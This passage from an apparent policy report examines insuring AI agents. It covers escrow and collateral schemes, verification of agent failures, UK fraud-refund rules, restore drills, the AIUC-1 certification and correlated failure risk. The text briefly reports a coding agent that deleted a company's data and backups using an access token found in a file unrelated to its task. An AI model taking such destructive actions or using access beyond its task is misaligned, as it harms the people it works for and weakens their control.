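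A job begins as a request, then passes through negotiation, transaction and evaluation before it closes. It can also be cancelled. At each stage, the rules allow only a few actions. For example, the business agent can't submit its work until the requestor has put the fee in escrow.

The protection depends on whether the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. An agent that makes slides doesn't, so ARS treats the work as a "fee-only" job and holds the fee until the evaluator approves the result. An agent that exchanges currency needs the money first. Its fee is still held in escrow, but the customer can also insure the money to be exchanged, and the underwriter can demand collateral from the agent.

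Fee-only jobs can still cause large losses. Hua and colleagues put tax filing in this group, although they warn that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. The retailer's customer-service agent would probably be in this group too. If it sent one customer's details to another, escrow might return only the $0.99 fee after an error that cost $40,000.

### One currency exchange

Hua and colleagues illustrate the rules with a customer called Andy, whose assistant hires an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

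| Step | What the parties do |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the agent asks for $2.00, and both sign at $2.00 |
| Fee | The assistant puts $2.00 in escrow |
| Quote | The underwriter asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the agent for $1.00 of collateral |
| Deposits | Andy pays the premium, and the agent locks up $1.00 |
| Release | The assistant approves, together with either Andy or the underwriter, and the agent receives the $10 |
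| Exchange | The agent changes the money and submits the bank's receipt |
| Evaluation | The evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement |

If the exchange succeeds, the agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim that states the cause, the loss and the evidence. If the policy covers the cause, the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy's limit, and the agent may forfeit its dollar. If Andy declines the insurance or the agent refuses to post collateral, the exchange goes ahead only if Andy signs to accept the whole risk.

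If the $10 disappears and the policy covers all of it, Andy loses only the $0.20 premium. The underwriter pays $10 and keeps the agent's dollar, so it loses $9 before counting the premium. With a $0.20 premium, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs fail this way.

Only the fee is held until somebody has checked the exchange. The $10 leaves Andy's control before then, and ARS doesn't require the underwriter to consider whether it could be recovered. If the agent bought Australian dollars by mistake, Andy could sell them and lose only the cost of the extra conversions. If it sent the $10 to a stranger, he might lose all of it. The second mistake should cost more to insure, but ARS leaves pricing to each underwriter.

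### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the insured part of ARS on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half of the jobs involved less than about $55, and 15% failed on average. Every failure lost the whole sum, with no partial recovery. The underwriter charged the expected loss remaining after collateral, plus a loading. Customers judged each agent by 100 past jobs and bought cover if it seemed worth the price. The share of agents willing to post collateral fell from 90% when the amount was negligible to 10% when it equaled the full value of the job. When an agent refused, half of the customers went ahead without insurance.

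With no loading, 44.6% of customers bought cover, customers' losses fell by 61%, and the underwriter finished with a balance of minus $1,412. A premium with no loading should break even on average, so this small deficit may just be due to chance, as the simulation used one fixed set of random numbers. When the underwriter doubled the premium, only 12.6% of customers bought cover and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter did best with a 60% loading, which left it with $9,431.

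Errors in judging risk mattered much more. An underwriter that missed all the risk charged nothing, and 82% of customers took its cover. Customers' losses fell by up to 91% in this part of the test, while the underwriter's balance dropped to minus $67,483. A real underwriter would have stopped paying long before then, and its customers would have lost their protection.

The simulation also makes the cover look better than it is, because its measure of customers' losses leaves out the premiums they paid. When the researchers varied the loading, the collateral requirement prevented 12% to 23% of failures, mainly because some jobs never went ahead. The results don't include the number of sound jobs it also stopped. For the tests of misjudged risk, the paper gives 19% as the highest reduction in failures but also reports reductions of 40% to 42%, so those figures are hard to use. Hua and colleagues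 don't present any of these numbers as estimates of real rates. They think pricing the risk is the main obstacle and moving the money is easier.

### Who decides whether the agent failed?

Deposits make it more contentious whether an action was sound, because the answer determines who gets the money. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an insurer stake its own money on an agent in return for a premium and access to the agent's private logs. A customer who suffers a loss can file a claim by posting a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier then decides the claim. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

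Hu and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, agents behave honestly and insurers pay every valid claim. But the proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that agents misbehave by choice, for their own benefit. The retailer's agent gains nothing by confusing two customers, so the threat of losing a deposit wouldn't prevent the mistake.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a system in which a vendor backs specific promises with money, such as a promise that its agent will email only people on an approved list. If a customer challenges a session, the vendor must hand over the agent's log within three days or lose the claim. Across three benchmarks, the system's automated verifier found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive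 rate of 6.7%. Detection rose to 79.8% when the agent's software recorded permissions and actions in a more structured form.

Suppose those rates held in practice and 10 of 1,000 sessions contained a violation. If customers challenged all 1,000, they would win about 6 valid claims and 66 invalid ones. The system makes each challenger post a bond, which the vendor keeps if the claim fails. The bond would have to be at least about 8% of the payout to make random challenges unprofitable. Precise promises can also fail to cover serious mistakes. If the approved list contained all of the retailer's customers, sending one customer's details to another would not break any promise.

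*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) comes closer to rewarding recoverability. Its system first tries to repair the damage, then pays for the remaining harm from the operator's bond, so an operator with better backups loses less of its bond. In simulated database errors, adding bonds to repair cut uncompensated harm by about half. The system excludes irreversible transfers and leaked data because nobody can reliably limit the loss in advance.

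The bonds also tie up a lot of money. In the database example, the operator deposits $10,000, enough to cover ten claims at once at up to $1,000 each. If that money could otherwise earn 8% a year, the bond costs the operator $800 a year even if nobody claims. Somebody also has to challenge inflated claims. When nobody did in the simulation, losses rose about fivefold.

### Cards and bank transfers

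For decades, some types of payment have been easier to reverse than others. A shopper who pays by card can often get the money back through a chargeback, in which the shopper's bank reclaims the payment from the seller's bank. A bank transfer is usually final once it arrives.

| | Card payment | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| When the recipient gets the money | Usually within a few days | Usually within seconds |
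| How the payer can reverse it | A chargeback, often possible for about four months | A request that the recipient can refuse |
| Usual cost | Often 1% to 3% of the sale, paid by the seller | Free for most consumers, and a small fee for many businesses |
| Who bears fraud | The card issuer or the seller | Until October 2024, often the payer; now, in many cases, the two banks |

The card fee suggests that sellers will accept a costlier and less final payment if it brings them customers, but it doesn't measure the cost of reversibility alone, because it also pays for credit, rewards and processing. Sellers also accept some false disputes, in which a buyer receives the goods and then contests the charge. Such a dispute may cost the seller the goods, the payment and a chargeback fee.

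Paying suppliers by card would protect the retailer if the goods never arrived. It would help less if the agent ordered the wrong goods, because chargebacks generally don't cover a buyer's own mistake.

### Making banks refund fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks somebody into sending a bank transfer, which banks usually can't reverse. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the terms. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money owes half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who wasn't careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the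 scam harder to resist.

Victims got back 86% of their losses in the first three months, more than £27 million, according to Payment Expert's *PSR sees early success in APP fraud reimbursement* (2025). By March 2026 the total had reached £316 million, or 88% of losses in reimbursable claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics also counted many losses that the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. On that broader measure, reimbursement rose from 54% to 65%.

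These refunds rarely reverse the original payment. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so the banks bore much of the loss. For an insurer, a right to such a refund moves the cost of an irreversible payment to someone else without making the payment easier to undo.

Refunds didn't cost the banks more in total, because there was less fraud to refund. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. That implies a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Scams not yet reported and a £39 million rise in international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, make this result less certain. If the rule caused that whole rise, the net effect lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

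The evaluation couldn't separate the rule's effect from other influences on fraud. But the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. This pattern is consistent with the new incentive, although firms with weak controls also had the most room to improve.

There is little sign so far that a right to a refund makes customers careless or tempts them to invent scams. PSR reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and Frontier Economics found that they rejected 0.2% as false claims by the customer, though some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so abuse could grow as more people hear of it. A business whose agent makes thousands of payments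 would have more reason to learn exactly what it could claim.

The rule wouldn't help the retailer if its agent paid the wrong supplier by mistake, because no criminal would have tricked anyone. The retailer would need a delay, an escrow or its own insurance.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Since October 2024, UK law has also let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had begun to delay higher-risk payments. The evaluation found more friction for customers, mainly on payments that looked risky, but no clear evidence that people were using bank transfers less.

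Delaying every payment would make little sense. If money is worth 8% a year to whoever is waiting for it, a two-day delay costs about 4.4p per £100. After the reimbursement rule took effect, scams took about 1.2p of every £100 that people sent by Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. Holding every payment for two days would therefore cost nearly four times as much as all the fraud it could prevent. If banks held only the riskiest 1% of payments, the cost would fall to about 0.04p per £100 sent.

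An agent may make mistakes more often than criminals succeed. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 0.1% of its spending to the wrong suppliers, and the retailer recovers half. The remaining loss is 5 cents per $100 spent, so a two-day hold on every payment would pay for itself only if it caught about nine in ten mistakes. A 30-day hold would catch errors that staff notice late, but it would cost about 66 cents per $100, far more than the loss.

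The retailer can avoid most of this cost by holding payments only until they are due. If a supplier gives it 30 days to pay, the agent can prepare the payment when the invoice arrives, and the retailer can cancel it until the due date. The supplier still gets paid on time. Holding a refund makes the customer wait, so the retailer might hold only large refunds or those going to a new account.

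## Can an insurer verify recovery, and what if many recoveries fail at once?

A retailer that can cancel a wrong payment or restore an overwritten record is a better risk than one that can't. Before charging it less, an insurer needs to know that the cancellation or restoration will work when needed, which the retailer itself may not know. PocketOS, for example, had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the data.

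### What there is to check

An insurer would start with a list of everything the agent can change and a way of reversing each kind of change. The retailer's agent edits records, pays refunds and sends emails, but a database backup can restore only the records. The list also goes out of date whenever someone gives the agent a new tool.

An undo procedure must work for large errors as well as small ones. A technician who takes ten minutes to restore one customer's record would need 83 hours to restore 500 records the same way. A restore that takes 20 minutes on a small test database may take most of a day on the live one.

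The insurer should measure recovery time from the agent's mistake, not from when a technician starts work. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, but too late for the customers who came to collect cars that Saturday. The loss grows with the time it takes to notice the error, find someone who can approve the restore and re-enter genuine changes.

The agent must also be unable to disable the safeguards that recovery depends on. An insurer could give a tester exactly the agent's access and ask them to delete the backups, shorten how long the system keeps them, and turn off the hold on outgoing email. If the tester can do any of these things, the agent could do them by accident. The tester should also search every file the agent can read for access tokens, because the PocketOS agent found the one it used in a file unrelated to its task.

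### Five ways to check

The costs in this table are rough estimates for a business of the retailer's size.

| Method | Cost | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | An hour or two of the customer's time | Which kinds of undo the customer believes it has | Wrong answers, including honest ones |
| Audit | Several days of an auditor's time | Whether settings, permissions and logs match the answers | Whether a restore works, and anything that changes after the audit |
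| Restore drill | A day or more of technicians' time, plus a spare copy of the system | Whether a restore works, how long it takes and what it loses | Errors that nobody would have noticed |
| Fault injection | Weeks to set up safely, then much less for each test | Whether staff notice an unexpected error and reverse it in time | Faults that the testers didn't think of |
| Live telemetry | Expensive to connect, then cheap for each customer | Whether last night's backup ran, and who can delete it | Whether the backup is usable |

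Underwriters who rely on questionnaires may be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked the better-run businesses, but Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap.

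Audits vary in quality. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK offer AI assurance services, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body.

A restore drill gives much better evidence, but a single success proves little. A restore process that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing one drill and a 66% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row. An insurer would need 29 straight successes to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in ten. Restoring a sample of 100 records tests more cases at once, but if all 100 come from the same backup, they count as only one test of whether that backup exists.

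Everyone involved in a drill knows that data is missing, so a drill doesn't test whether they would have noticed. In fault injection, also called chaos testing, testers damage a system on purpose. They might change 20 addresses in a realistic copy of the retailer's system without telling the staff who monitor it. This tests both whether somebody notices and whether the restoration works. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing where it applies, alongside red teaming and performance tests.

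Telemetry is data that a system reports automatically. A daily backup report would reveal within a day that the retailer's backup had started failing, whereas an annual questionnaire might not reveal this until the following year. Trout and colleagues expect cloud companies and model providers eventually to supply such data to insurers. But a backup job can report success after copying an empty table, so an insurer would still want an occasional drill.

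Whether a drill is worth its cost depends on the size of the policy. In the earlier example, the insurer expected to pay $49,000 a year to a retailer with good undo and $175,000 to one without it. If one in five applicants who claim to have good undo have no working undo, the insurer would pay an average of $74,200 per applicant, $25,200 more than it priced for. A $5,000 drill for each applicant would be well worth the money. For businesses with a tenth of the retailer's losses, the same mistake would cost an average of only $2,520 per applicant, so the insurer would do better with a questionnaire and telemetry.

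### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1, the standard that ElevenLabs met to get its insurance, combines an audit with technical tests. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published by ElevenLabs, that the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

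Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company and AIUC identify gaps in the agent's safeguards, which the company fixes. AIUC then attacks the live system with thousands of simulated cases to find problems such as leaked data and unsafe tool calls. An outside auditor reviews the evidence, which includes production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full review each year. AIUC may also update the standard every quarter.

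The release of 15 July 2026 contains no requirement or control on rollback, backups or restoring data. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the text. The most relevant provisions mainly prevent or stop errors:

- **Tool calls (D003):** Companies should restrict agents to approved tools, limit the speed and value of their transactions, and log what they do. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.
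- **Intervention (C009):** Users should be able to pause, stop or redirect the agent, but the whole requirement is optional.
- **Failure plans (E001 to E003):** Companies must plan how to respond to breaches, harmful output and costly false statements. The suggested steps include freezing the system and telling customers, but not restoring what the agent changed.
- **Logs (E015):** Companies should record the agent's activity. Making the records tamper-evident is optional.

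AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent trying to make an unauthorised refund. The evidence is the agent's permissions, transaction limits and logs, possibly a human approval, and a test in which assessors try to make the agent misbehave. None of this evidence concerns getting the money back after the agent has paid.

The retailer's agent could probably do well in these tests even if it had no way to undo its changes. It has permission to edit customer records, so changing the wrong customer's address may not look unauthorised. An insurer that relied on the certificate would learn something about how often the agent makes mistakes, but very little about how much each one would cost to repair.

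In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC goes further than its own standard, suggesting that financial institutions track the time they need "to detect, contain, reverse, or reconcile erroneous actions" and that regular tests of agents cover recovery. It also says that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up the product safely. This matters especially for undo, because the customer often controls the backups. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, and that one property website needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. A supplier can pass on its tested software but not a tested restore of the customer's own database.

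### The same company sets the test and sells the insurance

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which collect fees from the businesses they rate, an arrangement that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, independently accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

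Zeltser raises two further problems. Vendors choose their own auditors, who want repeat business and may be reluctant to look too closely. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "agent", so vendors decide which agent to certify. The retailer's supplier could certify an agent that answers questions and leave out the one that pays refunds. Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence if buyers check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

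AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, adds that these losses would reduce AIUC's commission. This is a real incentive, and credit-rating agencies had nothing quite like it. But a company that earns commission has less to lose than one that pays the claims. If AIUC earned 15% of a $100,000 premium, a $1 million claim could cost other insurers far more than AIUC would lose, even if they stopped working with it on that policy.

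The incentive also applies only to losses the policy covers. If a policy pays for lawsuits but not for restoring the customer's data, a failed restore may cost AIUC nothing. AIUC's published material doesn't make clear whether its policies pay for restoring data.

Insurers have helped write safety standards before. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark came to determine whether insurers would cover a product. Trout and colleagues offer this as a model for AI. Because the laboratory was backed by a group of insurers with their own money at risk from fires, it is a better precedent for a standard that several insurers share than for one that a single start-up controls. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says institutions should be free to use other frameworks.

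### When an answer turns out to be false

Insurers can also discourage false answers by refusing to pay after a loss. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance and said it required multifactor authentication for administrators. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers investigated and said the company had used this protection only for its firewall, not its servers.

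In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. The policyholder agreed in August, so it lost its cover for the ransomware attack and for any other claim under the policy. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on how accurate such an answer has to be.

A statement about undo could easily lead to the same dispute. Suppose the retailer says in January that it backs up its data, and the backup starts failing in March. The answer was true at the time, so the insurer would need a separate term requiring the retailer to keep the backup working. If the backup had already failed in December without anyone noticing, the answer was false but honest. In many US states, including Illinois, an insurer may be able to rescind the policy over an honest mistake if it materially affected the risk.

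UK law is less severe for businesses that make honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the claim to the share of the correct premium that the business paid. A retailer that paid $75,000 for a policy that should have cost $269,000 would receive 28% of each claim, or about $9,800 instead of $35,000. The larger the discount for undo, the more the retailer would lose if its undo didn't exist.

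Either remedy protects the insurer after the event, but the retailer learns only when it most needs the money that it has little or no cover. More precise questions would help both sides. Instead of asking "Can you reverse your agent's actions?", which is easy to answer with a confident yes, an insurer could ask for the date of the last restore, how long it took, which actions it covered and a copy of the log.

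### Too few claims, and agents that keep changing

Insurers normally check their prices against past claims. Xu and colleagues couldn't do this because agents have no claims history yet. Even a growing market may not provide enough claims quickly. To estimate a claim rate to within 10%, with 95% confidence, an insurer needs nearly 400 claims. If one customer in 50 makes a claim each year, the insurer would need about 20,000 customers to get that many in a year.

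By then, many of those customers would be using different agents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. If claims became a poor guide after four months, the insurer would need about 60,000 customers to collect 400 useful claims in time.

It also isn't obvious whether past data would lead an insurer to overestimate or underestimate losses. An AIUC analysis presented by Trout and colleagues found that public incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, and an insurer that relied on the 2023 rate would have expected about five times as many incidents in 2025 as there were. At the same time, the largest losses seem to have grown. In an early case, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy.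 Later, a solar company sued Google over false AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues warn that the incident data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

Evidence about recovery may stay valid longer than evidence about errors. When a vendor replaces the model behind the retailer's agent, the error rate can change overnight, but the retailer still has the same database and backups. A restore drill from before the update remains useful unless the new version has different tools or permissions. AIUC recommends that institutions reassess an agent after such changes, including changes to its recovery controls. An insurer could ask for a new drill when the agent gains access to another system, rather than wait for the annual renewal.

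Drills also produce data without anyone suffering a loss. Real errors that customers reverse in time would add more, but they rarely become claims. AIUC proposes that institutions share records of such near misses, including how long each error took to detect and which control limited the damage. Insurers have pooled data successfully before. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which malpractice insurers shared data on claims against anaesthetists, who received premium reductions of 15% to 25% for adopting the resulting safety practices.

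### How many recoveries can fail together

Even if an insurer tested every customer's undo perfectly, it would usually test one customer at a time. Such tests could miss accumulation risk, which is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. For recovery, this could happen in at least three ways.

A model provider could release an update that makes thousands of agents confuse customers with similar names. A failure at a cloud company could cut businesses off from both their databases and their backups. A fault at a backup company could corrupt every customer's copies, which might cause no claims at first because nobody needs a backup until something else goes wrong.

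The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how a single update can both cause damage and obstruct the repair, although it involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Trout and colleagues estimate the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

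Recoveries can also fail because too many customers need help at once. Suppose an update damages the databases of 1,000 businesses, and the hosting company's staff can repair 40 a day. If each database has seven days of history, the staff can repair only 280 before the undamaged versions expire, unless the host keeps them longer. The other 720 businesses could be unable to recover their data even if each had passed a restore drill the month before.

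This risk is high because agents depend on few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the clearest new problem for insurers, since insurance normally relies on losses being independent. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but couldn't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many.

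### Why adding customers doesn't remove the risk

If customers' losses are independent, an insurer can make its results more predictable by insuring more customers, because bad luck at one tends to offset good luck at another. Xu and colleagues show what happens when a shared failure, or common shock, can affect everyone. They write customer i's loss as:

Yᵢ = (1 − Z₀) × Yᵢ(ordinary) + Z₀ × Yᵢ(shared)

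Z₀ is 1 if the shared failure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the probability that it happens. Every customer has the same Z₀, so the failure affects either all of them or none. As the number of customers, N, grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

Var[(1/N) × ΣYᵢ] → q(1 − q) × (E[Y(shared)] − E[Y(ordinary)])²

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average, and E means the expected value. The remaining variance is the chance of a shared failure, times the chance of no shared failure, times the square of the difference between the average losses with and without such a failure. N doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so adding customers can't reduce the variance below that level.

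Suppose every customer is like the retailer with good undo. In an ordinary year, the insurer expects to pay each customer $49,000. But each year has a 2% chance that a fault at a shared backup provider makes undo fail for everyone, which raises the expected payment to $175,000 per customer. The table gives the standard deviation of the average payment per customer.

| Customers | If undo never fails for everyone at once | With a 2% chance of a shared failure |
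|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41,400 | $46,000 |
| 10 | $13,100 | $22,200 |
| 100 | $4,100 | $18,100 |
| 1,000 | $1,300 | $17,700 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $17,600 |

Increasing the number of customers from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the average loss per customer by about 90% when losses are independent. With the shared failure, the reduction is less than 3%, because the failure alone contributes a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) × $126,000 = $17,640, regardless of the number of customers.

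The possibility of a shared failure adds only $2,520, or about 5%, to the average yearly claim payment per customer, so an insurer looking at averages could easily miss it. But if the failure happened, an insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect to pay $175 million in claims after collecting about $75 million in premiums.

### Keeping undo separate from the agent

The formula squares the difference in expected payment between a year with a shared failure and an ordinary year, so the worst failure is one that both increases errors and blocks recovery. Suppose a faulty model update, again with a 2% chance each year, triples the number of errors. If undo also fails, the expected payment that year rises to $525,000 per customer, and the standard deviation can't fall below about $66,600. If undo keeps working, the expected payment is $147,000, and the minimum standard deviation is about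 $13,700.

An undo system that doesn't share suppliers with the agent is therefore worth much more to an insurer than its effect on one customer would suggest. To give credit for this, the insurer would need to record each customer's model provider, cloud host and backup provider. Two retailers could pass identical restore drills, but if one keeps its only backup with the cloud company that hosts its agent, a single failure could disable both the agent and the backup.

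Spreading customers across suppliers helps less. If the insurer in the first example divided its customers equally among three backup providers whose failures were independent, the minimum would fall from about $17,600 to $10,200. But the providers might rent computers from the same cloud company, and then their failures wouldn't be independent.

Insurers could also all miss the same problem. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance companies or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepted the same restore test, and the test missed a common fault in backup software, they would all have given discounts for undo that didn't work.

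### Who pays for a shared failure?

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they can't currently insure, such as failures by upstream model providers. The advice makes sense for an insurer that could otherwise owe $175 million in a single year. But the retailer would lose its cover in the year its errors multiplied, and standard contracts may leave it with little to claim from its suppliers. Trout and colleagues also say that businesses will need cover for interruptions caused by AI supplier failures.

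The exclusion could also be hard to apply. Suppose the model provider releases an update on Monday, the retailer changes its agent's instructions the same day, and the agent starts overwriting the wrong records on Tuesday. To find the cause, an investigator would need logs of the model version, the instructions and each tool call, and might have to repeat the requests on the old model. Trout and colleagues say insurers can't enforce such exclusions without suitable logs.

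Xu and colleagues list limits, reinsurance and a public backstop as alternatives to exclusion. Unlike an exclusion, a limit leaves the retailer with some cover. If the policy capped payments at $100,000 per customer in a year with a shared failure at the backup provider, the insurer's standard deviation in the first example could fall to as low as about $7,100. The retailer would bear the rest of its losses, which would average at least $75,000 in such a year.

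Reinsurance passes part of the loss to other insurers, but they may already be exposed to the same model provider through other policies. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, which would need government support.

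## Would such prices lead developers to build agents that can be undone?

Suppose insurers could verify undo and absorb a shared failure, and so could charge less for recoverable agents. Lower premiums would change how developers build agents only if four conditions held. The insurer must be able to tell which agents are recoverable. The discount must be worth more than undo costs to build and run. The business that gets the discount must be able to choose the agent's design or persuade its supplier to change it. Rival insurers must not offer the same low price to businesses without undo. Nobody has tested all four conditions for agents, but the retailer's figures and older kinds of insurance suggest which are likely to fail.

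### Where the chain could break

Insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether their claimed safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. A $5,000 restore drill would provide much of this missing information for a customer as large as the retailer. But some insurers may not want it. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and an insurer that excludes a loss has no reason to reward a customer for reducing it.

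A small discount would be enough for the retailer. Its undo system costs $30,000 a year and saves it $10,800 in losses that it would otherwise pay itself, so any discount above $19,200, or about 7% of its original $269,000 premium, would make the system worth installing. A business with a third of the retailer's losses and the same running costs wouldn't recover those costs even with a 25% discount, because its total saving would be only about $26,000.

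A vendor can spread the cost of undo over many customers, but insurance discounts can cover that cost only if enough of them have policies that reward undo. Suppose undo would cost a vendor $1 million a year, and each of its 1,000 small customers could buy insurance for $5,000 a year, less 25% if the agent had undo. If all of them bought such policies, the discounts would total $1.25 million a year, and the vendor could recover its costs through higher fees. If only one in ten did, the discounts would total $125,000, and the vendor would need another reason to build undo.

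Competition between insurers could strengthen or weaken the incentive to build undo. If two insurers can both see that a retailer has good undo, neither can overcharge it for long, because the other would offer a fair price. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurers entering a new market sometimes undercharge risky customers to win business and collect claims data faster than their rivals. If a price war cut the premium for a retailer without undo to $90,000, while a retailer with undo still paid $75,000, undo would save only $15,000 in premiums. With the $10,800 in avoided losses, the total saving would be $25,800, which would no longer cover the cost of the undo system.

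Competition also gives insurers less reason to pay for tests. If one insurer funds a restore drill, the customer can show the result to a rival, which can charge slightly less because it didn't pay for the drill. Trout credits the general argument to the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, and cites studies, including one of public house insurers in Switzerland, as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in reducing losses.

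### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Legal scholars have disagreed for years about whether insurers can act as private regulators. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that they can, because once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids. Insurers also know more than most customers about how much a precaution is worth. A retailer knows whether it has a backup, but it may not know how much money the backup saves.

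Ben-Shahar and Logue also prefer prices to uniform rules because customers' costs differ. Suppose a second retailer has the same losses as the first, but undo would cost it $250,000 a year because its software is old. A rule requiring undo would force it to spend $250,000 to avoid $136,800 of losses. With a fair discount, the first retailer would install undo and the second would sensibly pay the higher premium.

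Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that the tools insurers use, such as deductibles and inspections, mostly offset the carelessness that insurance creates. On this view, a fair test of insurance's effect on safety compares insured companies with uninsured ones, rather than with companies whose insurers ignore safety.

The retailer's figures support the objection. Under a flat premium, the retailer keeps only $10,800 of the $136,800 a year that undo saves, but without insurance it would keep the full amount. Cutting the premium by what the insurer saves on claims would therefore only restore the incentive that insurance had removed. The incentive would be stronger than it was without insurance only if the insurer's loading also fell, or if the retailer had previously underestimated its losses.

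Insurance can add more to the incentive to build undo when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes. Take a small vendor with $50,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss for which it would be liable. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the vendor can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500. An undo system that reversed nine in ten such losses at no cost would be worth $450 a year to the vendor and $9,000 to an insurer covering the whole loss. A premium that reflected the $9,000 saving would give the vendor a much stronger reason to build the system. Trout points out that such a company has little reason to buy the insurance, so somebody has to require it.

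Trout, who works at AIUC, is more cautious about ordinary product failures. He finds that insurers have limited scope to improve safety when the victims are the manufacturer's own customers, because a manufacturer that harms its customers also loses sales. He expects more from insurance against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. The overwritten record harms the agent vendor's customer, while the misdirected email harms someone who never dealt with the vendor. Undo works far better on the record than on the email, so a discount for it would apply mostly to harms to customers, where Trout expects insurers to have the least effect.

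He does see a role for insurers in certifying qualities that buyers can't judge for themselves. The ability to undo an agent's actions is a good candidate, since a buyer can watch an agent answer questions in a demonstration but can't easily tell whether last week's data could be restored.

### Prices and entry requirements in other industries

When insurance makes an industry safer, the cause may be something other than premiums. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list risk-based pricing as one of seven ways in which insurers influence behaviour. The others include choosing customers, writing contract terms, advising on prevention and working with public regulators. In the precedents for pricing recoverability, the party that pays the premium also can't always make the improvement that would lower it.

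| Precedent | Who pays the premium | Who can make the improvement | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices for recovering stolen cars | Car owner | Car owner | Price |
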